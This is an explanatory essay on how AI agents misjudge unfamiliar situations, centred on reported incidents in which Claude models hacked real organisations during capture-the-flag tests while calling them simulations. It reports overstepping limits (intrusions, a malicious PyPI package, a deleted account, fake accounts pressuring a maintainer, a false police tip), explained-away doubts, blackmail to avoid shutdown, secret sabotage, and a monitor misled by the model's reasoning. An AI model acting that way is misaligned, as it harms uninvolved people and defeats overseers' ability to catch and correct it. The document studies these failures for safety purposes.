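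All these questions name the fact that has changed, but real requests often don't. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) gave eight leading models from the first half of 2026 two kinds of question about people who had recently died or left office. One direct question was whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died on 5 March 2026, was alive. An indirect one was a request for veteran British computer scientists who could write the foreword to a new book. The study kept an indirect question only if the model, with search turned off, recommended the person all three times it was asked. The table shows how much less accurate the models were on indirect questions.

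| Search set-up and reasoning effort | Median drop, deaths | Median drop, departures from office |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own search, low effort | 40.5 points | 18.7 points |
| Model's own search, high effort | 27.5 points | 15.0 points |
| Common set-up, low effort | 42.5 points | 13.0 points |
| Common set-up, high effort | 21.8 points | 8.2 points |

In the common set-up, the instructions gave the date and the model's cutoff and told it to search before answering anything that might have changed. The models still missed many deaths, mostly because they didn't search. Claude Opus 4.7 did not search for 68% of the indirect questions about deaths at low effort and 23% at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right almost 80% of the time. GPT-5.4 went from 35.5% correct at low effort to 94.5% at high effort, so a model that searches enough can nearly solve this test.

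The rates overstate how often users would meet the problem, because the researchers chose questions that each model would get wrong if it relied on its memory. Inviting a dead author is embarrassing rather than dangerous, but the same gap could matter for an agent that recommends a drug or pays an invoice, since its user may not think to mention that the guidance or the account has changed.

An agent could check every fact its answer relies on, but this would take many more searches. Phukan and colleagues doubt that even this would be enough, because an agent can check only the assumptions it thinks of. They imagine a traveller who asks where to go on safari next month. The agent confirms that a famous reserve is open and recommends it, without finding out that a drought has driven the animals elsewhere.

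## What happened when agents took the real internet for a simulation?

In 2026, several AI agents, all versions of Anthropic's language model Claude, attacked real organisations during exercises that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. In these capture-the-flag exercises, a model gets a fictional story and a target machine, and has to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. The models did have internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, and reports that neither company had noticed.

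Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and reported three incidents on 30 July. In September, it reported a fourth, from January, and said a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs. In each run, a single model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

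### The four incidents

In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to hack a fictional company. A document suggested that the company's staff would install a software package that did not yet exist, so the model planned to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account. Many email providers required a phone number, and the model tried to get money to pay for one before it found a free provider that didn't. It published the package after about 1,400 actions, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malware. One of these systems leaked its login details, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

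Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its time attacking the right target without finding the flag. It then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, broke in and downloaded user data. It did this in four runs, and in one of them it also deleted a user's account.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the exercise automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. It searched for the target elsewhere and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times over the rest of the run. Between attempts, it got into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

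| Model | How it described the systems it attacked | What ended the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Research model | Part of a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | It used up its token budget |

Only two of the four models took the internet for a simulation. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real website with real users. The Opus 4.6 version never called its surroundings simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the machines it was attacking as connected with the exercise. The models shared a broader assumption that anything they could reach was there for them to attack.

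### Where the assumption came from

In a properly sealed exercise, the assumption that everything is part of a simulation is true. The agent can reach only the machines the designers put there, and attacking them harms nobody. The belief therefore holds only within that domain, and no test inside a sealed exercise could have shown it to be false. It became false when a connection was left open, even though nothing in the model had changed.

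The models did not remember earlier exercises, because a test does not change a model's weights. They could have got the assumption from the prompt, which contained a false statement, and from training. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suspects this inclines its models to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about one in 4,000 training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and reasoned that this was acceptable because the website or application was a mock-up. In one case, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card. The model was right that these sites were fake. Such episodes became rarer as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded them consistently.

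The prompt is easier to fix. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises people who write such exercises to tell the model that it should not access the internet, rather than that it has no access. If a configuration mistake gives the model access, the statement becomes false but the instruction still applies.

### The year 2026 as proof of staging

Shortly after deciding to publish the package, Mythos 5 noticed that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups looked genuine and considered that it might be on the real internet. It wrote that publishing to the real registry would be an attack on the real world, and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates, although they were genuine. It also took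 the systems' 2026 date as proof that somebody had staged them.

The argument from the date works only if the present is some earlier year. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models tend to place the present near the end of their training data, but models are nearly always used later than that. An agent that is wrong about the year can therefore seem to have strong evidence that the real internet is staged. In a hypothetical example, an agent initially considers a staged network and the real internet equally likely. It thinks that designers set the clock to 2026 on one staged network in five, whatever the true year, and that all other clocks are right. If the agent is 99% sure that the year is 2025, a 2026 date should make it about 95% sure that the network is staged. If it considers 2025 and 2026 equally likely, the same date should make it only about 55% sure.

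The research model reasoned similarly. It had checked a certificate against the genuine one and found an exact match, but then raised the possibility that the exercise was running in a sealed replica set in the future. The same inference appeared in later tests that Anthropic designed to provoke bad reasoning. One model argued that it was really 2025, so certificates on the real internet would carry 2025 dates.

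### Two explanations from the same company

In July, Anthropic largely accepted the models' written reasoning. It said they had attacked real systems because they falsely believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It called this belief arguably reasonable, given what they had been told in the prompt, and noted that such exercises often include realistic details. It therefore considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. Even then, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 had gone further than a well-behaved model should.

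The September report withdrew much of this. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its only evidence was what they said they believed. It now described the models as having two faults, biased reasoning (a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify carrying on) and recklessness (a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm). It still thought the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been sealed.

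Both explanations can be true, since an agent can sincerely hold a false belief that it reached by biased reasoning. But they predict different responses to new evidence. An agent that attacks only because it believes its targets are fake should stop when it learns they may be real, whereas a reckless one should continue. To test this, Anthropic edited the evidence in the transcripts and let the models continue from there. The same kind of test can help separate a wrong belief from a wrong goal.

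### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Before editing anything, Anthropic checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. It showed each result that the model's commands had returned during the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the result came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to be real. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

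Some of this gap arose because the original model had read the statement that there was no internet access, which gave it good reason to start out sceptical, and the copies had not. Anthropic also asked the copies a direct question, while nobody asked the original anything. That difference explains little of the gap, because leaving out the results on which the original took no view raises its figure only to about 1.5%.

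But enough contrary evidence should change the mind of an agent that starts out confident it is in a simulation. If the agent is 99% sure and then sees seven independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, it should put the chance that the internet is real at about 56%. The signs in the incident were not fully independent, because a designer who fakes one realistic detail may well fake others. Still, Mythos 5 had hundreds of results and never ran a systematic test.

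Anthropic also cut the transcript off at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after committing to publish the package, the model said they might in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real had been growing. Late in the run, the share jumped back to about 40% when the system replaced the older part of the transcript with a summary. This suggests that the model's long record of continuing the task was influencing its answers, though the share fell after an earlier summary.

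The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. The rate rose from 13% to 27%, which Anthropic considers a small effect. When the model admitted a slight chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back 56% of the time and stopped or reduced its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when challenged and continued.

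The attack would have been reckless even if the agent had sincerely believed there was only a 5% chance that the target was real. If breaking into a real firm does $100,000 of damage, a 5% chance of doing so is an expected loss of $5,000, to gain a flag that is worth nothing outside the exercise. At 1%, the expected loss is still $1,000.

### Changing the evidence, but not the action

Anthropic then edited the transcript just before two decisions and had the model continue for five turns from each, with another Claude model imitating the outside systems' responses. At action 67, Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. Without edits, it wrote in about 11% of continuations that its target might be real. When Anthropic added signs of reality, such as genuine certificate details, that figure rose to 88%. But the model went outside the exercise in about 45% of continuations whether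 Anthropic added signs of reality, added signs of a simulation, or made no edits. At action 58, before it had done any harm, it went outside the exercise in roughly 74% to 89% of continuations under the same three conditions. In one continuation, the model wrote that the registry looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

This is good evidence that the model's stated doubts had little influence on its next steps. It doesn't show that the model thought its targets were real, because the model could write that they might be real while thinking it very unlikely. At the end of these continuations, Anthropic also asked the model whether it might be affecting real people or systems. The model said it might be in 10% of cases without edits and 17% with signs of reality, and the margins of error overlap.

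When Anthropic instead inserted a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation or a replica, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of the continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish one. The model's beliefs about its surroundings therefore did affect its actions, but apparently only when no room for doubt remained. Alternatively, the line may have acted like an instruction to stop, without changing any belief.

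Anthropic's reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope had a strong effect that quickly wore off. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time after one turn of its own activity, and 40% after three turns. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects that the same tendency to keep going biased how the model interpreted new evidence.

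The researchers also used a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary language. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model referred to its surroundings as simulated, the description included some indication that they were real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic calls the result inconclusive. It does not establish that Mythos 5 knew its surroundings were real when it wrote that they were simulated.

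### A model that stopped, and one that lacked permission

The research model tried harder to find out where it was, writing about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning while testing whether the internet was real. Some of what it found did point to a simulation. For example, a well-known public storage site was missing, and some replies came back implausibly fast. But the model leaned too far toward that conclusion. It labelled 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy that saw each piece alone labelled 66% that way. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

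Near the end, the agent recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic found this encouraging and thought it might be a sign that more advanced models behave better. Anthropic later restarted the run at that point many times, letting it continue for up to ten actions, and the results made the agent's decision to stop look more like luck.

| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which the model backed off |
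|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company name and other details made to look fake | 0% |
| Neutral text added to the model's reasoning | 14% |
| Reasoning made to assert that the systems were simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning made to assert that they were real | 100% |

In this model, a firm statement in its reasoning about whether the systems were real determined whether it stopped. That is much closer to a belief that guides action than Mythos 5's behaviour was. But the experimenters wrote that statement, so the result shows what the model does once its reasoning contains it, not how readily the model would reach that conclusion alone. When the real company's name was visible, the model backed off in only about one in 18 reruns.

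A low chance of stopping can still add up over a long run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it would have a roughly even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if the same momentum carried over from one decision to the next, the model might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the research model could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, the model did so every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When Anthropic instead showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model never attacked the real systems, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated. If a model can neither solve a task nor abandon it, it has many chances to mistake a real system for a simulated one.

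For Opus 4.7, the important belief was about permission. When questioned during the attack, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it was authorised to access the system 75% of the time. It reasoned that it was authorised because the company was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. When Anthropic added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the share of reruns in which the model engaged with the company's system barely changed, from 69% to 67%. A banner prohibiting access cut the share to 23%, and nearly all of those reruns involved only reading pages or data. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

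Opus 4.7 is therefore the model whose harmful actions best fit an ordinary false belief, though a banner that forbids access is partly an order as well as evidence. The model also held the belief carelessly. In reruns, it raised the question of ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always admitted that it had no permission.

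### Newer models, and monitors that believed the story

Anthropic also tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Opus 5 every time. But in reruns from the point where the research model had turned on its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back.

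Each rerun covered a single turn and started from another model's actions, so Anthropic also built full simulations in which an automated tester tried to elicit bad behaviour.

| Simulated test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did something severely harmful in a capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Tried to get out of its test environment | 59% | 15% | 0% |
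| Attacked another company in a simplified copy of the OpenAI incident | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In every capture-the-flag run in which a model did something severely harmful, it had described the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 called the whole environment simulated in 76% of these runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but wrote that the people it met were bots or actors. The newer models called the environment simulated less often, and when they did, they were also less likely to do severe harm.

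All these descriptions were correct because the tests were simulations, which makes the results hard to apply to the real world. A model that attacks fake targets because it has correctly noticed that they are fake may be harmless on the real internet, unlike a model that calls any inconvenient target fake. The percentages also come from a tester that was trying to provoke bad behavior, so they overstate how often it would occur in ordinary work.

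A model's false account of its situation can also mislead its monitors. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, which uses another language model to review transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat them as having no real consequences. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The false description therefore raised the expected loss by making the harm less likely to be caught. Anthropic's released models have filters that would have blocked the three incidents reported in July, but these were switched off for the exercises.

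Anthropic, which trained the models, did all of this analysis and relied heavily on language models to grade the answers. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate investigation with access to transcripts and staff. METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is based solely on Anthropic's August risk report, so it is not a check on the September findings.

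### An incident with the internet open on purpose

A separate incident occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where testers had deliberately given models internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. That person refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

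Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have solved the task as intended, so an impossible task can't explain every case. AISI found 19 such actions across seven models, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the prompts contained mistakes, but an accidental connection can't be the explanation here.

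Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the AISI exercise as a simulation to study why this happened. Mythos 5 again often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This is strong evidence against explaining its conduct by an honest mistake alone. However, the model was asked separately from the attack, and a model can give an answer when asked that it would not have reached unprompted. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

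Researchers disagree about what to emphasise. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and worries that talk of rogue agents hides the human decisions behind such incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, takes the agents' choices more seriously, because similar behaviour has appeared at several companies that have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. The experiments give some support to both views, because an open connection and permissive prompts made the harm possible, and different models in the same position behaved very differently.

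### When models behave worse because they think it is real

Believing a situation is a test doesn't always make a model more dangerous. In experiments reported in 2025, models acting as autonomous agents blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. The models misbehaved more often when they said the situation was real than when they said it was a test, the opposite of the pattern in the 2026 simulations.

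One possible reason is that the models thought the tests were measuring different things. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested has a reason to behave well. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the operators have asked the model to attack, and if the targets are fake, attacking them is just part of the task. The effect of believing "this is a simulation" would then depend on what the model thinks the simulation is for.

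Mythos 5 made the opposite error from a model that called the blackmail situation real. That model's error hurt nobody because the victims were fictional, but Mythos 5 mistakenly called its situation simulated when it could reach other people's systems.

There is little later evidence on the link between suspecting a test and misbehaving. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models a fictional research job that included an experiment the models might object to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it said it might be in a test (58%) and in 4 of the 8 where it did not (50%). With so few runs, the difference could be chance. Other models rarely mentioned a test, but a model may suspect one without saying so.

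### A false tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed more unintended actions by its models on real websites. Moon (2026) covered the disclosure in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

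One of these actions was a false tip to the police. The tip alone is not evidence that the model thought it was in a simulation. It might have sent the tip because its task seemed to call for it, without considering whether anyone would read it. Mythos 5 had behaved similarly in training, where it sometimes entered invented personal details into forms on mock websites and excused this by saying the sites were fake. That was harmless in training, but a false tip can take police officers away from real cases, whatever the model believed.

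## Will a capable agent notice and correct its own errors?

An agent that wrongly believes a door is unlocked will push it, find that it doesn't move, and have a reason to change its mind. But if the CoinRun agent wants to reach the right-hand end of the level, getting there gives it no reason to change its goal. A capable agent might therefore drop its false beliefs soon after entering a new domain but keep its wrong goals. In that case, errors in belief should become less dangerous as agents improve, and the models that took the real internet for a simulation were not yet capable enough to notice their mistake.

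### Why beliefs might improve while goals do not

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) predicts that an AI system will at some point become highly skilled in fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but that its alignment will not keep up. An aligned system here is one that pursues the objective its developers chose and lets them shut it down. Soares explains the difference with an "attractor well" for accurate thinking. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons share a simple logical structure, just as the same arithmetic applies to every pile of apples. A system that has learned some of these lessons tends to learn the rest. But accurate thinking can serve any objective, and Soares sees no similar force pulling the system towards the one its developers want.

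Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and hunger and sexual desire served that end. When people became clever enough to understand this, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes. Soares adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction.

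He also imagines a company that trains a system to accept being shut down and to stop convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. After the system's abilities improve sharply, the training against wishful thinking still works, but the shutdown training fails because a system that is switched off can't achieve its goals.

Soares meant this as a warning about goals. He supports its reassuring half, about wishful thinking, only with the general idea of the attractor well. Claude Mythos 5 made much the same error in 2026 when it convinced itself that its surroundings were simulated. Soares could reply that his prediction concerns far more capable systems, but then it gives no reassurance about the agents people use before those systems arrive.

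A commenter on Soares's essay objects that evolution is a poor analogy for an agent that plans. Evolution selected behaviour directly, whereas a planning agent can test plans in its world model for any situation it can imagine. The commenter thinks this helps alignment carry over to new situations, though not nearly enough. Such testing helps less with false beliefs, because it can't reveal errors in the world model it relies on.

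### The opposite prediction

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, expects the opposite of what Soares expects, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. For example, checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know when things aren't going the way they want long before they can do much about it. In language models, the part that scores answers during training is often a small addition to a much larger network, and it works well without much attention from developers. Models also learn a great deal about human values from text, since people constantly write about those values.

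Soares had anticipated the point about values. He thinks a model's good answers to moral questions are little evidence either way, since a system can know what people want without wanting it. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly denies that the main obstacle is AIs being mistaken about what their supervisors want. Millidge concedes that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent that doesn't plan everything explicitly. He also concedes that an agent optimising hard against a learned measure of value may find flaws in that measure.

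False beliefs would account for more of the remaining danger if Millidge is right than if Soares is. Soares's prediction implies that a highly capable agent in a new domain will understand its situation and pursue the wrong thing, while Millidge's implies that it will more often know what people want and be wrong about how to get it.

Millidge also suggests that an agent assume an outcome is bad whenever its value is uncertain. This rule helps only an agent that knows it is uncertain. An agent that is sure it can restore any deleted file, for example, has no reason to apply it.

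*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of this debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous the AI will be and how closely people will supervise it. Its author ends up mostly pessimistic.

Even a very capable agent can correct a false belief in time only if three conditions hold, and any of them can fail. The error must lead to something the agent can observe and didn't expect, the agent must interpret that observation fairly, and the damage done by then must be bearable.

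### Errors that cause no surprise

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to be unlike anything in a model's training. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize examined 160 recorded runs by those two models, along with their reasoning.

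In a game called ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 thought that clicking teleported its character. This was false, but the first level was forgiving enough that it still finished in 37 actions. The second level required it to match shapes and push things. By then it had settled on the theory "click each target to fill it", and it never recovered. Winning the first level had given it some reason to trust its theory.

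The same thing happens with beliefs that an agent never tests, like the commuter's belief about the back road. A new situation may also look like an old one. In an online discussion, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, one participant proposes that a factory robot shut down when its sensors show something that doesn't fit the patterns of its training, such as open sky behind an emergency exit. Another replies that a new machine with its own AI might look ordinary enough to pass this check, even though the robot had never worked beside another AI.

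Agents also aren't surprised by harm unrelated to their goals. For example, an agent asked to free disk space might delete a folder that holds tax records. The free space increases, confirming every prediction the agent made, and the owner discovers the loss a month later.

### Surprises that the agent explains away

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how people and models learn unfamiliar environments and respond when something changes. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, some resembling Atari games and others simulating things like plant growth. The player first explores a world with no goal or reward, and may reset it at any time. They then take one of three tests: choosing the right picture for a hidden part of the grid, spotting when one of the rules changes, or bringing part of the grid into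 a target arrangement.

The 517 human participants did better than all five models, which included Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had only one attempt. But the models' reasoning also showed that even when they recognised that the test contradicted the rules they had learned, they tended to keep using those rules in their predictions. Warrier and colleagues give examples of this but don't report how often it happened.

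The models also did less to test their theories. Resets made up 12.5% of the different actions people tried, and waiting to see what happened made up about as much. No model reached 7% for the two combined, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset the world at all in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before, which would let them see whether the same actions had the same results. The models did so much less. (Warrier and colleagues suggest that people use resets as experiments, but they haven't shown that this caused the better scores.)

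An agent can update its probabilities correctly and still keep a false belief if it has a plausible enough alternative explanation for each failure. Suppose it is 99% sure that it can restore deleted files, but knows that a busy server would still make 5% of attempts fail. If the belief is false, every attempt fails. After one failure the agent should be about 83% sure, and after two only 20%. If it thinks the server causes half of all attempts to fail, it needs seven failures before it should consider the belief more likely false than true.

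ARC Prize's recordings show that some wrong theories came from the models repeatedly mistaking new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, and the models mistook other games for Tetris, Pong or Frogger. The belief that "things that look like Breakout work like Breakout" is domain-bound, and it led the models to waste actions on controls and objects that worked differently in the new games.

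Considering more theories wasn't enough either. Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory and act on it. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including right ones, but had trouble settling on any of them. In ka59, it correctly identified the two targets and the second character but never built a plan around them. In a game of mirrored movement, Opus 4.7 discovered a correct new rule at step 227, then drifted into invented rules about punching holes.

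### Mistakes that come too early

Both agents learn the truth from experience, but only after the owner has lost files. If each lost file costs the owner $10,000, the agent that changes its mind after two failed restorations has cost $20,000, and the one that needs seven has cost $70,000.

ARC-AGI-3 contains a mild version of this problem. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, an early choice could rule out finishing in the lowest possible number of actions, however well the player did afterwards. The player had no way to know this when choosing, but the only consequence was a worse score. By contrast, even if Mythos 5 had later corrected its belief, that could not have undone the installation of its malicious package.

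Each copy of an agent may also have to make the mistake itself before it learns to avoid it. A language model doesn't carry what it learns in one conversation into others unless somebody saves it and passes it on. If 1,000 companies each run a copy of the file-deleting agent, and every copy corrects its belief after two failures, the losses total $20 million.

### Scores in 2026

The models in those ARC-AGI-3 recordings are now well behind the leading models. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. The score depends on efficiency as well as success. It squares the ratio of human actions to the agent's actions, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets about a quarter of the credit for a level. By December, several models had nearly perfect scores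 in one set-up.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October–December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November–December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November–December | 81.2% | 97.7% |

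The latest standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and most of the other scores come from ARC Prize. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the provider adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning. Preserving it greatly improved the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, which got 7.8% when the test discarded its reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model overtook Opus 5 once it could keep that reasoning. An agent that remembers its conclusions but not the reasons for them may find it harder to tell which conclusion is wrong when something unexpected happens.

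ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model writes down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own and uses them to plan. With the provider adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In a test that let it run code, it built a model of a maze with moving guards and wrote a program to check its predictions against what it observed. The AutumnBench models lacked this habit of checking. Astra's use of it is good evidence that the best agents can now find and repair wrong theories in worlds of this kind.

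But errors are easy to correct in these worlds. The rules are deterministic, so repeating an experiment gives the same result. A serious misunderstanding usually stops the player from finishing some level, and the only penalty for an error is extra actions. ARC Prize itself points out that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

Also, only the strongest models score well. ARC Prize's *Results* page for late 2026 lists Grok 4.7 at 10%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at under 6% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at under 3%. Companies often choose small, cheap models like the last two for routine work.

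It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games still are. Anthropic developed Opus 5, the first model to make a big jump on them, after the format became public. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the researcher Guanghan Ning tested the model on a private set of puzzle games. In a game built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replies that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated case. Ning later said that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

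A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 evidently doesn't guarantee reliable work elsewhere. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. They may have fallen short for many reasons besides false beliefs.

### Do agents know when they have failed?

An agent that doesn't know it has failed has no reason to look for the error. The agents that relied on outdated experience of calendar and task software almost always reported success after failing, so their reports were almost no help in telling success from failure. Checking the stored result could have revealed the failure.

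An agent might instead judge beforehand whether it is likely to succeed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) tested this in Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model a secret side task to do during its main job without a monitor noticing, and told it to attempt the side task only if it was confident of staying undetected. With the most effective wording of this instruction, the model attempted just one of the tasks in the SHADE-Arena collection and succeeded about 35% of the time. That was well above its usual rate, so it may have picked an easier task on purpose, but it still failed about two times in three on the only task it had judged safe. In a second collection, the same wording made the model attempt fewer side tasks and succeed at a smaller share of those it tried.

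Anthropic thinks the improvement in the first collection may be a coincidence, and hiding from a monitor is an unusual skill. The model's poor judgement of its chances is reassuring here because it makes secret misbehaviour easier to catch. The same weakness would be a problem in an agent that had to decide whether it knew enough to change a company's database.

### Fewer errors, larger stakes

Capable agents may make fewer errors and correct more of them, but people respond by giving them more to do, which can increase the overall risk. Anthropic's risk update on Mythos Preview describes the model as the company's "best-aligned" release to date by a significant margin, but also as probably posing a greater alignment risk than any before it. The update compares it to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the seasoned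 guide for harder climbs and go with them to more remote places. Mythos Preview was so reliable that Anthropic's staff used it widely, often giving it more access to their systems and involving humans less often than with earlier models. On the rare occasions when it went wrong, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task.

Some invented figures show how this can happen:

| Agent and job | Tasks with a harmful error | Loss per uncaught error | Chance that nobody catches it | Expected loss per task |
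|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent, close supervision | 10% | $1,000 | 10% | $10 |
| Newer agent, same job | 1% | $1,000 | 10% | $1 |
| Newer agent, more access and less supervision | 1% | $20,000 | 50% | $100 |

The newer agent makes a tenth as many errors, which would cut the loss to a tenth in the old job. In its new job the loss is ten times what it was, because the stakes are 20 times as high and an error is five times as likely to be missed. Greater capability would reduce the loss here only if it cut the error rate by more than a factor of 100. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch, as when a stronger model's faulty programs passed routine checks more often than a weaker model's.

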